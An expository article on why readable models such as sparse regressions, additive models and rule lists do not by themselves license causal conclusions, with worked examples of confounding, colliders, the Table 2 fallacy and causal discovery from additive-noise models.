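# Do intrinsically interpretable models license causal conclusions about the world?

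## What a readable model states and what a causal claim states

An intrinsically interpretable model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose own form a person can read and follow, such as a short equation or a handful of rules. People fit these models to data partly to predict an outcome and partly to learn about whatever produced the data. The second aim creates problems because a short formula that fits well looks much like an account of what causes what. Statisticians have argued for decades about when a causal reading is justified, and machine-learning researchers have joined the argument as readable models have become candidates for making decisions about patients and borrowers and for overseeing AI systems.

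### Kinds of readable model

The oldest kind is linear regression, which predicts an outcome by a weighted sum of variables. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace its use back to Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet at the start of the nineteenth century. A sparse linear regression keeps a few of the variables and sets the weights of the rest to zero. One common tool for this is the lasso, a fitting method that shrinks the weights until many of them vanish. With thirty variables to choose from, the result might look like this example from the statistician Leo Breiman, Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*:

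y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇

Each weight is the amount by which the prediction moves when that variable goes up by one and the others stay put.

A generalised additive model replaces the weights with curves. A model of hospital risk might be risk = f(age) + g(blood pressure), where f is flat until age 60 and then climbs, and g is lowest in the middle of the blood pressure range. The reader finds the height of the curve on each variable's graph and adds the heights together. A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements: if the patient is over 70 and has a fever, predict 0.6; otherwise, if the patient smokes, predict 0.3; otherwise, predict 0.1. Symbolic regression uses a computer to search for a short formula that fits the data. It might return d = 4.9t² from timed drops of a stone.

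Any of these models can grow too big to read. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. In the strictest sense Lipton considers, a model is transparent only if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. A regression with thousands of terms fails that test, and a compact neural network might do better. So interpretability is a property of a particular fitted model, and belonging to a given model family does little to guarantee it.

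Researchers use post hoc explanations to describe opaque models after training. A saliency map highlights the pixels whose change would most alter an image classifier's output. A local surrogate is a sparse regression fitted to the opaque model's predictions around a single case. Such explanations can mislead people about the model. Lipton points out that the saliency map may look very different after a change to one pixel. Users of a readable model avoid this problem because they read the formula that computes the prediction, but this advantage only helps them understand the model.

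### Observing and setting

A barometer is the standard illustration of what can still go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives a version from Richard Jeffrey, in which a fall in atmospheric pressure causes both a drop in the barometer's mercury and, shortly afterwards, a storm. The mercury is a good predictor of storms, but pushing it down would not cause one.

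Two kinds of probability distinguish these facts. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X was observed to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. Setting a variable this way is called an intervention. Observational data are recorded without any intervention.

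The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works through a case of the same shape, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman eat bananas and also gives her migraines. Its numbers carry over to the weather. Suppose the pressure is low on one day in five. On those days the mercury drops with probability 0.9 and a storm comes with probability 0.9, independently of each other. On all other days both probabilities are 0.1. The mercury then drops on 26% of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and on 0.18/0.26 of those, about 69%, the pressure really is low. Therefore

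P(storm | mercury drops) ≈ 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 ≈ 0.65

and the same arithmetic gives about 0.12 for days when the mercury stays up. Now let someone force the mercury down every morning. A forced drop carries no news about the pressure, which is still low on one day in five, so the probability of a storm is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. It is also 0.26 if someone holds the mercury up.

An analyst with long weather records but no pressure readings could fit a very readable model to them:

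probability of storm = 0.12 + 0.53 × (1 if the mercury drops, 0 if not)

No model that uses only the mercury can forecast better than this one, and more records of the same kind will only make the estimate of 0.53 more precise. But moving the mercury has no effect on the weather.

### The vocabulary of causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. *Causal Models* has a gas grill as its example, with the noise left out:

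Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

A variable's causal parents are its direct causes among the variables in the model. Gas level and igniter are the parents of flame. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the meat comes out at 3, well done. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If someone lights kerosene in the grill so that the flame burns at 1 regardless of the gas level, the second line becomes Flame = 1. The meat comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3.

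These equations look just like the output of a symbolic regression, but their equals signs mean something different. If everyone always presses the igniter, the grill's records fit "Gas level = Flame" exactly as well as "Flame = Gas level", so there is no arithmetic reason to prefer either. Setting the flame with kerosene distinguishes them, because it leaves the gas level unchanged.

In the barometer story, low pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed or selecting cases by it can make unrelated causes appear related. Suppose that whether a cook opens the gas on a grill is independent of whether the cook presses the igniter. Among grills with no flame, the two are still related, because if the cook pressed the igniter, the gas must be off.

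An adjustment set is a set of variables that, when held fixed in the analysis, removes the confounding between a cause and its effect. Pressure does this for the barometer and the storm, since on low-pressure days a storm is equally likely whether or not the mercury drops. An analyst cannot get a valid adjustment set simply by including every recorded variable, partly because some may be colliders. Under a standard test, the back-door criterion, the set must exclude anything the supposed cause affects and must block every path between it and the effect that starts with an arrow pointing into the cause.

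A question is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, and causal questions often are not identifiable. Suppose X and Z are related but become independent once Y is fixed. *Probabilistic Causation* explains that we cannot determine from the probabilities alone whether X causes Y and Y causes Z, Z causes Y and Y causes X, or Y causes both X and Z.

A Rashomon set is a collection of different models that fit the same data about equally well. The name goes back to Breiman, who took it from a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts and tell very different stories. Thirty variables allow about 140,000 regressions with five variables each, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the best. Breiman sets the equation quoted earlier beside another of practically the same accuracy,

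y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂

and the two have no variable in common. More data may thin out a Rashomon set. More data of the same kind do nothing for a question that lacks identifiability.

### Three claims that readers run together

Someone who calls a term in a readable model important may be making any of three claims. A model claim is that changing this input changes the model's output. A prediction claim is that this variable helps predict the outcome. A causal claim is that changing this variable in the world changes the outcome.

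For the storm formula, the model claim is true, and anyone can see from the formula that switching the input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0.12 to 0.65. The prediction claim is also true, but confirming it requires checking forecasts against new days. The causal claim is false. Molnar and colleagues are careful about this distinction when they describe the weights in linear regression as the features' effects on the prediction. They also give an example similar to the barometer, wet ground, which helps forecast tomorrow's weather because it is a sign of today's.

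Reading the model establishes only the model claim. Even prediction claims can be wrong, as Breiman found with the records of 155 hepatitis patients and 19 variables. In a logistic regression (the counterpart of linear regression for yes-or-no outcomes), variables 7 and 11 had the largest standardised coefficients. A regression on those two alone misclassified 22.9% of patients, worse than the 20.6% error from predicting that everyone survives. A random forest, which takes a vote among many randomly built decision trees and is too complex to follow by eye, identified variables 12 and 17 as important. With either of them alone, the forest's error was 14.3%. The two are highly correlated, so a model that includes one gains little from adding the other. A zero coefficient in a sparse model is therefore weak evidence that a variable is uninformative, and even weaker evidence that it has no effect.

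Mistaking a predictive claim for a causal one can do harm. Lipton discusses a model by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Presumably those patients did better because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The asthma term predicted outcomes well under the usual care. But if a hospital used it to decide who could wait, asthma patients might lose the treatment that had made their risk low.

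A model can also predict a cause from its effect. Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"*, consider a case where Y causes X and an analyst builds a model that predicts Y from X. Interpreting any weight in that model as the influence of X on Y is always wrong, because X does not influence Y. The same applies to any other summary and any other kind of model. They suspect, but did not test, that people commonly misread the feature-importance scores of opaque models in the same way.

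### How interpretability became tied to causality

Their comment responds to an essay Breiman wrote twenty years earlier, which divided statistics into two cultures. The data-modelling culture, to which Breiman assigned 98% of statisticians, assumes a form for the process that generated the data, often a linear regression, and draws conclusions from the fitted parameters. The algorithmic culture treats the process as unknown and judges a model by its predictive accuracy. Breiman complained that the majority's conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". One of his examples is a study that modelled university salaries using gender and 25 other variables. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted it as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that the analysts had focused on the model and neglected the problem,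 including whether the data could answer the question.

Breiman's remedy was to get the predictions right first, because he thought higher accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. Predictive accuracy is not enough for causal conclusions, however. Breiman pictures nature as a box that takes in x and gives out y, and he tests a model by whether its output matches nature's for the same x. But observational data contain only the values of x that nature supplied. The storm formula matches the frequencies for all of those values but is still wrong when somebody pushes the mercury column down. David Cox raised a similar objection in a reply printed with the essay: much prediction concerns conditions quite unlike those behind the data, such as the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. Bradley Efron added that the ultimate goal of most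 statistical surveys is to identify causal factors.

Pearl at first took Breiman's two cultures to be descriptive and causal modelling. After rereading Breiman's essay, he concluded in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that both are descriptive and that only one has an interpretable style. He still grants the interpretable style a potential for causal interpretation that opaque models lack. Bonvini and colleagues call the choice of modelling method "orthogonal" to whether the assumptions for causal inference hold. These positions are more compatible than they seem. A regression coefficient can equal a causal effect if the regression contains the right variables and has the right form, but whether the regression meets these conditions depends on the world and can't be determined by looking at the coefficient.

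Lipton's survey of the machine learning literature found that causality was one of several motives for wanting interpretable models. Researchers train models only to find associations, then interpret them in the hope of learning about nature. Lipton warns that an unobserved cause may always lie behind an association, and that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on which other variables the model includes. Lipton gives readable models the more modest role of supplying hypotheses for scientists to test. Lipton grants that linear models seem to have the better record in the study of nature, but sees no evident theoretical reason why they must.

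The argument has since moved to the internals of language models. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often describe associations as if they were the effects of interventions. If the activations in one layer predict when a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes the refusal.

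Pearl states as a theorem that nobody can answer a question about interventions without experimental data or assumptions about such data. A good fit to observational records supplies neither, and making the fitted model readable does not change that. The remaining question is which assumptions or experiments a causal claim requires.

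## How confounding changes the coefficients of a readable model

Interpreting a regression causally means assuming that it contains the right variables. When that assumption fails, the error is easiest to see in linear regression, because a few lines of algebra give its exact size.

### A missing common cause

Suppose that Z affects both X and Y:

X = Z + U

Y = bX + 2Z + E

Here U and E are noise, and Z, U and E are independent with variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is b, meaning that if someone sets X one unit higher from outside, Z does not change and Y goes up by b on average.

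An analyst who has no record of Z regresses Y on X alone. With plenty of data, the slope settles at the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The variance of X is 1 + 1 = 2. The covariance of X and Y is 2b from the first term of the equation for Y, plus 2 × Cov(X, Z) = 2 from the second. Therefore

slope = (2b + 2) / 2 = b + 1

The extra 1 is the omitted-variable bias. If c is the effect of Z on Y (here 2), the bias is c × Cov(X, Z) / Var(X). It is zero only if Z has no effect on Y or no correlation with X.

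When b, the true effect of X on Y, is 0, the analyst still reads "Y = 1.0X". When b is −0.5, the fitted slope is +0.5, which has the wrong sign. When b is −1, the fitted slope is 0, and a sparse model would drop X even though it affects Y.

More data does not correct the error. With b = 0, the standard error of the slope is about 0.12 for 100 records and 0.012 for 10,000, so the 95% confidence interval narrows from roughly 0.76–1.24 to 0.98–1.02, which still excludes the true value of 0. Testing the model on fresh records won't reveal the error either, because a slope of 1 is the best linear forecast of Y from X.

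Regressing on both X and Z removes the bias and gives coefficients of b and 2, but this requires an accurate measurement of Z. Suppose b is 0 and the analyst instead has W, which is Z plus independent noise of variance 1. Regressing on X and W gives each a coefficient of 2/3, so adjusting for W removes only a third of the bias.

### Variables that should stay out

Including some of the available variables in a regression makes a causal estimate worse. One kind is a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts. If M = X + noise and Y = M + noise, raising X by one raises Y by one. But a regression of Y on X and M gives X a coefficient of 0, because X affects Y only through M. That coefficient correctly describes the direct effect of X, but it would mislead anyone deciding whether to change X, because the total effect is 1.

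Colliders are worse, because they create effects from nothing. Let X and Y be independent with variance 1, and let C = X + Y + noise, again with variance 1. Regressing Y on X alone gives 0, the right answer. Adding C gives

Y ≈ 0.5C − 0.5X

For a given value of C, a high X means that Y probably contributed less, so X gets a negative coefficient. The share of the variance in Y that the model explains, R², rises from 0 to 0.5. An analyst who picked the more accurate of these two regressions would pick the wrong one.

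A simulation by Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, has the same problem in a model that looks excellent. They drew data from a structural causal model in which every relationship was linear with a coefficient of 1, then fitted a linear regression:

ŷ = 0.329x₁ + 0.323x₂ − 0.327x₃ + 0.342x₄ + 0.334x₅

R² was 0.943. The five coefficients are nearly the same size, yet x₃, x₄ and x₅ do not cause Y at all.

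A simple structure would produce these numbers. Let x₂ = x₁ + noise, Y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, x₄ = Y + noise, and x₅ = Y + x₃ + noise, where x₁, x₃ and the noise terms are independent and each have variance 1. Then x₁ + x₂, x₄, and x₅ − x₃ are three estimates of Y with independent errors of variance 1. The best forecast is their average, which gives x₃ a coefficient of minus one third and every other variable a coefficient of one third. The variance of Y is 6 and the forecast's error variance is 1/3, so R² is 1 − 1/18, or 0.944. But x₄ and x₅ are effects of Y, and x₃ is unrelated to Y. The regression uses x₃ only to subtract its contribution to x₅. The real causes, x₁ and x₂, each have a direct effect of 1 on Y, three times their coefficients.

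Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* that researchers consider the best set of predictors for an outcome to be its Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In their example, a wine's quality affects its price, so price helps predict quality, but the market where the bottle is sold also affects price. A model that relies on price may do well on held-out bottles from the same market but fail in another.

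### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe the participants in Table 1 and list the coefficients of a single regression in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain why readers should not interpret all the rows of the second table in the same way. In their example, researchers want the effect of HIV infection on the ten-year risk of stroke. Age affects smoking, HIV and stroke. Smoking affects HIV and stroke. The researchers adjust for both:

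log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

If the diagram is right, β₁ is the total effect of HIV on the log odds of stroke. But β₂ is only the part of smoking's effect that does not pass through HIV, and β₃ leaves out age's effects through smoking or HIV.

Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured variable U that affects smoking and stroke. β₁ still estimates the effect of HIV on stroke, because U is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model holds fixed. β₂ is now biased, because U confounds smoking and stroke. β₃ is also biased, because smoking is a common effect of age and U. Holding smoking fixed makes age and U related, so the age coefficient includes some of U's effect.

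An example with invented numbers shows how large the differences can be. In it, all the variables are continuous scores, a linear stroke score replaces the log odds, every arrow in the diagram has a strength of 1, and every independent source of variation has a variance of 1. The regression on HIV, smoking and age then gives the following.

| Variable | Fitted coefficient | True direct effect | True total effect |
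|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Age | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

Age has the smallest coefficient but by far the largest total effect. A regression on age alone would correctly estimate that total effect of 4, since nothing in the diagram confounds age. Unless someone measures U, no choice of adjustment variables gives the correct total effect of smoking.

So a regression that correctly estimates the causal effect of one variable can still have misleading coefficients for the others. According to *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on regression in epidemiology, estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and says the coefficients of the adjustment variables are not worth reporting. This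 advice is awkward for anyone who wants a readable model to explain its subject, because a sparse regression has the same layout as Table 2 and appeals to people because they can go through it term by term.

### What a sparsity penalty selects

The lasso picks the coefficients that minimise

½ × average squared error + λ × sum of the absolute values of the coefficients

where λ is the price of using coefficients at all. The first part rewards prediction and the second rewards economy. Neither has anything to do with what happens under an intervention, and economy can actively favour the wrong variable.

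Suppose A and B are independent causes and Y = A + B. A third variable, S, has no effect on Y but has a correlation of 0.98 with it, because A and B both affect S. All three inputs have variance 1. As the lasso penalty λ falls from a high value, S enters the model first, because A and B each have a correlation of only 0.71 with Y. S remains the only variable in the model until λ has fallen to about 9% of the value at which S entered. By that point the model is sparse, easy to read and explains 95% of the variance in Y, even though its only variable has no effect on Y.

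Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, found this pattern in a simulated business. They generated records of 10,000 customers and trained boosted decision trees to predict who would renew a subscription. Advertising spend had no effect on renewal in the simulation, but it rose with a customer's monthly usage and after a recent product upgrade, both of which raised renewals. Advertising was one of the trained model's three most important features. Dillon and colleagues attribute this to regularisation (penalties on complexity), because a model is simpler when one feature summarises several causes. Boosted trees are not readable and the test did not include the lasso, but the explanation applies to any method that penalises complexity.

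The same simulation omitted a variable, customers' need for the product. Discounts slightly increased renewals, but the model associated larger discounts with fewer renewals because the sales staff gave the biggest discounts to customers who had little need. The model captured the effect of the regional economy well because the economy was independent of the other factors that affected renewals.

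The model also associated more bug reports with more renewals, which would make most managers suspicious. But nobody would be surprised to read that advertising increases renewals, so a company might discover that mistake only after spending money on advertising.

A penalty can also remove a confounder from the model. If X and Z are closely correlated, the lasso may keep X and set the weight of Z to zero. The omitted-variable bias then returns, even though the analyst's data included Z.

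### When a fitted curve is a causal effect

Under the right conditions, a term in a predictive model does equal a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, worked out such conditions for the partial dependence plot, a common way to display what a model does with one input. To draw it, an analyst sets X to some value x in every row of the data, leaves the other inputs C as they are, and averages the model's predictions g. Repeating this for many values of x traces a curve:

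partial dependence at x = average over C of g(x, C)

Zhao and Hastie noticed that this is the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment,

E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over C of E[Y | X = x, C]

The two match if g is a good approximation to the expected value of Y given X and C, and if C is a valid adjustment set for X and Y. Zhao and Hastie had opaque models in mind, but the result also applies to readable ones. In a linear regression or a generalised additive model, the partial dependence plot of a variable is its line or curve, moved up or down by a constant. Under the same two conditions, then, a reader may take that line or curve as an average causal effect.

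The condition on C is demanding because C contains every other input, and together they have to meet the back-door criterion. The mediator regression above fails this condition, and one of the diagrams in the paper shows a less obvious failure. A variable X₄ affects both X₁ and Y, so the analyst has to hold it fixed. But X₄ is also a common effect of X₃, which affects X₁, and X₅, which affects Y. Holding only X₄ fixed therefore links X₃ to X₅ and opens a new path between X₁ and Y. Adding X₃ or X₅ to the model closes that path. An analyst needs the diagram to know this, and the diagram has to come from knowledge of the subject.

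Zhao and Hastie used the method to study how air pollution affects housing prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution does not cause any of the other predictors, such as crime, the number of rooms and distance from the city centre, and that these predictors block every back-door path. With each of three learning algorithms, the price curve was roughly flat until nitric oxides reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then it dropped. They say that the drop may be causal or may come from leftover confounding, and that further investigation is needed to tell which. Even if their assumptions hold, those assumptions support a causal reading of only the pollution curve. The same model's curve for industrial land would not show the total effect of industry on prices, because industry presumably causes pollution, which the model holds fixed.

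A good fit matters especially for simple models. Suppose X = Z² + noise and Y = 2Z² + noise, where Z is a standard normal variable and the noise has variance 1. X has no effect on Y, and Z is a valid adjustment set. But a linear regression on X and Z gives X a coefficient of 4/3, the same as if Z were left out, because a straight line in Z cannot capture Z². A generalised additive model with a curve for Z would give X a flat line. The analyst has measured everything necessary, so the bias comes entirely from choosing the simpler linear model.

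Li and colleagues give a condition that covers all the terms of a model. If the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects, the model's response to a change in one input is that input's controlled direct effect, meaning its effect while the other inputs stay fixed. Other variables may be missing. On synthetic data that met these conditions, ordinary predictive models estimated effects about as accurately as specialised causal methods did. Li and colleagues stress that the causal reading depends on the model's inputs, not on whether the model is interpretable. In practice, it is hard to know that no direct cause is missing. In the first example of this section, nobody could tell from X and Y alone that Z exists.

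### Counterfactuals about the prediction

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, use "causal interpretability" for a different property. They consider a model that makes a prediction Ŷ from an image, such as whether people would rate a face as attractive. They ask what the model would have predicted for the same person if some feature had been different, for example if the person had not been smiling. This counterfactual is about the model's output, Ŷ, rather than whether smiling makes anyone more attractive.

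Hwang and colleagues define the property for a class of models, where a model includes both the predictor and the causal process that generates the features V and the image X. A class is causally interpretable with respect to a question Q if Q is identifiable within it, meaning that any two models in the class with the same observational distribution P(V, X, Ŷ) give the same answer to Q. They prove that predictors working directly from the pixels never have this property for questions of this kind.

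Concept-based predictors, which use features that people understand, such as gender, smiling and high cheekbones, do not necessarily avoid this problem. The paper's counterexample is an easy-to-follow rule that predicts "attractive" if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. If a man photographed smiling and with high cheekbones had not smiled, the rule's prediction would depend on whether his cheekbones would still have been high. They might not have been, because smiling raises the cheeks.

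Suppose 60% of smiling people and 30% of unsmiling people have high cheekbones. In one causal process that fits these frequencies, two unrelated chance events determine whether a person has high cheekbones, one when the person smiles and the other when the person doesn't. The man's photograph then gives no information about the unsmiling case, so the probability that the rule would still predict "attractive" if he weren't smiling is 0.3. In another process, high cheekbones require a trait that 60% of people have, plus either a smile or a second trait that half of people have. This gives the same frequencies, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But the man has high cheekbones, so he must have the first trait, and the probability for him is 0.5. The two processes therefore give different answers for the same rule and the same data.

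Hwang and colleagues then prove exactly when such questions have a single answer. Let T be the features the predictor uses and W the features that the question changes. Every question about W has a unique answer if and only if

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

where ND(W) stands for the features that W does not affect, directly or indirectly. The predictor may use the smile itself and may use gender, but it may not use cheekbones if the question is about smiling. When the condition holds, the calculation is simple. The analyst estimates the features from the image, overwrites the smile, leaves the others unchanged and runs the predictor again.

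For any list of questions, there is a unique largest set of permitted features, which contains the features permitted for every question on the list. Adding features to the predictor can therefore reduce the number of questions it can answer but never increase it, and adding questions can shrink the permitted set but never enlarge it. The theorem only covers which features are allowed, so how much accuracy the predictor loses depends on how useful the excluded features would have been.

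Hwang and colleagues measured this trade-off on 60,000 synthetic images of handwritten digits, each with a colour and sometimes a bar across the top. The digit affected whether the bar appeared, and the correct label depended on all three features. A predictor that used all three was the most accurate, but estimates of what it would have predicted for a different digit were far from the truth. The predictor restricted to digit and colour was less accurate, but the same estimates for it were correct. Estimates for a different colour, which affects neither the digit nor the bar, were correct for all the predictors they tested.

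The paper also tests the method on photographs of celebrities, where nobody knows the true counterfactuals. A predictor using only smiling and gender gave higher attractiveness scores when the person was imagined smiling, but predictors that also used cheekbones often did not. The paper notes that the first result fits common sense. This is weak support, because the question was about how a predictor behaves and common sense about smiles is a belief about faces.

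The barometer shows how far this property is from a causal claim about the world. The storm formula uses only the mercury, so for a question about the mercury, T and W are the same and the criterion holds. The formula is therefore causally interpretable in the sense of Hwang and colleagues. It correctly shows that on a day when the mercury dropped, holding it up would have lowered the forecast, though doing so would not have lowered the chance of a storm. The criterion needs no assumption about hidden confounders of the features because it concerns the forecast, and a predictor responds only to its inputs. The analyst therefore knows everything that can change Ŷ, but has no complete list of what affects the weather.

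### Adding causal guarantees to readable models

Double machine learning, which Dillon and colleagues recommend, is one of several methods that aim to estimate effects in the world while keeping a readable model. It estimates the effect of one chosen variable. The analyst trains one model to predict that variable from the possible confounders and another to predict the outcome from the same confounders. The analyst then subtracts each prediction from the actual value and regresses the remainder of the outcome on the remainder of the variable. In the example with X, Y and Z, removing the part of X that Z predicts leaves U, and removing the part of Y that Z predicts leaves bU + E, so the regression slope is b. The two prediction models can be as complicated as necessary, but the final result is a single number. In the subscription simulation, the method correctly found no evidence that advertising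 affected renewals (p = 0.85), because the data included both confounders of advertising. It could not have corrected the discount estimate, because the data did not include customers' need for the product.

In *Learning Interpretable Models with Causal Guarantees*, Kim and Bastani (2019) adapt any algorithm that learns readable models, including the lasso and decision trees, to predict a treatment's effect on an individual. They first train a neural network designed to compensate for differences between treated and untreated people, then use it to predict every person's outcome with and without the treatment. The readable model learns from this completed dataset, in which treatment is no longer related to a person's characteristics, as in a randomised trial.

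They prove a bound on the readable model's error in predicting individual effects:

¼ × error ≤ 2 × imitation error + network's error on observed outcomes + group mismatch − 2 × outcome noise

Imitation error is how far the readable model departs from the network. Group mismatch is how much the treated and untreated people still differ in the network's representation of them. The proof assumes strong ignorability and overlap. Strong ignorability means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Overlap means that everyone had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated.

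The gains in their experiments were uneven. On a dataset about infant health with simulated outcomes, where the true effects are known, the method reduced the typical error of a decision tree with up to six levels from 4.31 to 3.67. The lasso's error fell only from 5.78 to 5.73. The neural network's error was 0.93, so most of its accuracy in estimating individual effects was lost in making the model readable. On a dataset about job training, the method improved the treatment decisions of ordinary decision trees but made those based on the lasso slightly worse. Kim and Bastani attribute this to the network, which was no better there than some of the simple models it was meant to improve.

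Neither experiment tests what happens when strong ignorability fails. If a confounder were missing, the network would learn the biased effect and the readable model would copy it. Kim and Bastani acknowledge that the assumption often fails in practice and often can't be checked from the data. They see this as a reason to want readable models, because an expert who can follow the model may notice an effect that makes no medical sense. Experts have caught errors this way, as with the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk. But this works only when the biased coefficient looks strange to an expert, and the advertising coefficient would have looked normal.

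## When the form of an equation reveals the direction of cause

In the examples so far, the causal diagram had to come from knowledge of the subject. Some researchers argue that part of it can come from the data, because the true causal direction usually allows a simpler description than the false one. If they are right, preferring simple models means, to some extent, preferring causal ones. The argument is easiest to follow with two variables, X and Y, one of which causes the other.

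### Two Gaussian variables

Let X be Gaussian (normally distributed) with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Y = X + E

where E is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Y then has variance 2, and regressing X on Y gives

X = 0.5Y + E′

where E′ is Gaussian noise with variance 0.5, independent of Y. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, show that every linear relationship with Gaussian noise has a reverse equation like this one, which produces exactly the same joint distribution. Each direction needs one slope and two variances, so neither is shorter, and each equation explains half the variance. They differ only about interventions. If X causes Y, setting Y to 10 leaves the average of X at 0. If Y causes X, it raises that average to 5.

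Allowing more complicated equations makes the direction of cause harder to identify. For practically any two continuous variables, an analyst can write Y as a function of X and noise independent of X, and can also write X as a function of Y and noise independent of Y. The direction can become identifiable only if the analyst restricts which functions and which kinds of noise are allowed.

### Linear equations with non-Gaussian noise

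*Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2012) restricts the form of the equations enough to identify the direction of cause. Its model, LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), assumes that every relationship is linear, that no common cause is missing from the data and that the noise is not Gaussian.

Suppose again that Y = X + E, but now X and E are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that all values in that range are equally likely. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1 and leaves E as the residual, the part of Y that the equation fails to predict. This residual is uniform between −1 and 1 whatever the value of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of 0.5 and the residual

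R = X − 0.5Y = (X − E) / 2

R is uncorrelated with Y, but its range depends on Y. When Y is 0, R can range from −1 to 1. When Y is 1, R can range from −0.5 to 0.5. When Y is 2, X and E must both be 1, so R is 0. An analyst who is sure that the relationship is linear with independent noise can therefore rule out Y as the cause.

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) uses to explain the method, covers the general case. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, any variable in both sums must be Gaussian. Here Y and R both contain X and E, which are uniform, so the two can't be independent. For two linearly related variables, the causal direction is identifiable if and only if at least one of them is non-Gaussian, according to *Functional Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (2024).

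The fitted equations, Y = X and X = 0.5Y, still don't reveal the direction of cause. They are equally short, and both have an R² of 0.5, because swapping the variables in a regression with one input never changes R². All the evidence is in the residuals, which people rarely see when they read a sparse regression.

### Curved relationships

*Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, 2008) extended the idea to curves. In an additive noise model, Y = f(X) + N, where f can be any function and N is independent of X. The distribution of Y then has the same shape at every value of X and only shifts up or down. In the reverse direction, the distribution of X usually changes shape as Y changes, so no additive noise model fits. For example, if X and N are Gaussian, a reverse model exists only when f is a straight line, so f(X) = X + X³ has none.

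The theorem covers smooth functions and smooth distributions that are positive everywhere. Under a mild condition, for a given curve and noise distribution, the distributions of X that also allow a reverse model form a family with at most three free parameters. The space of all possible distributions of X has infinitely many dimensions, so a reverse model exists only by rare coincidence.

Hoyer and colleagues give other exceptions besides the linear Gaussian case. In one, Y = −X + N, where X and N both have a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. The reverse model X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) + noise fits just as well. Allowing more flexible equations can therefore make the causal direction impossible to identify. LiNGAM would identify it here because no linear reverse equation fits, but an analyst who also allows curves could not.

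To apply the method, the analyst fits a curve in each direction and tests whether the residuals are independent of the input. One direction, both, or neither may pass. Hoyer and colleagues tried this on the Old Faithful geyser. The model in which an eruption's duration determines the wait until the next eruption passed easily (p = 0.5), and the reverse failed (p = 4.4 × 10⁻⁹). When they paired each wait with the eruption after it, both directions failed. For 349 German weather stations, the model in which altitude causes temperature had p = 0.017, and the reverse had p = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The true direction fit far better, but it would also have failed at the 2% threshold they used in their simulations.

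### Shorter descriptions

Code length links independent residuals to simplicity. The minimum description length rule selects the model that gives the shortest combined code for the model and the data. To compare two causal directions, an analyst adds the code length of the supposed cause to that of the effect's residuals. Mooij and colleagues quote an identity showing that the total is shorter for the direction whose residuals share less information with the input.

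In the uniform example, coding X and then E takes 1 + 1 = 2 bits per record, ignoring a rounding constant that is the same in both directions. Coding Y and then R takes about 1.72 + 0.72 = 2.44 bits. For 1,000 records, coding in the true direction saves about 440 bits in the uniform example and none in the Gaussian example.

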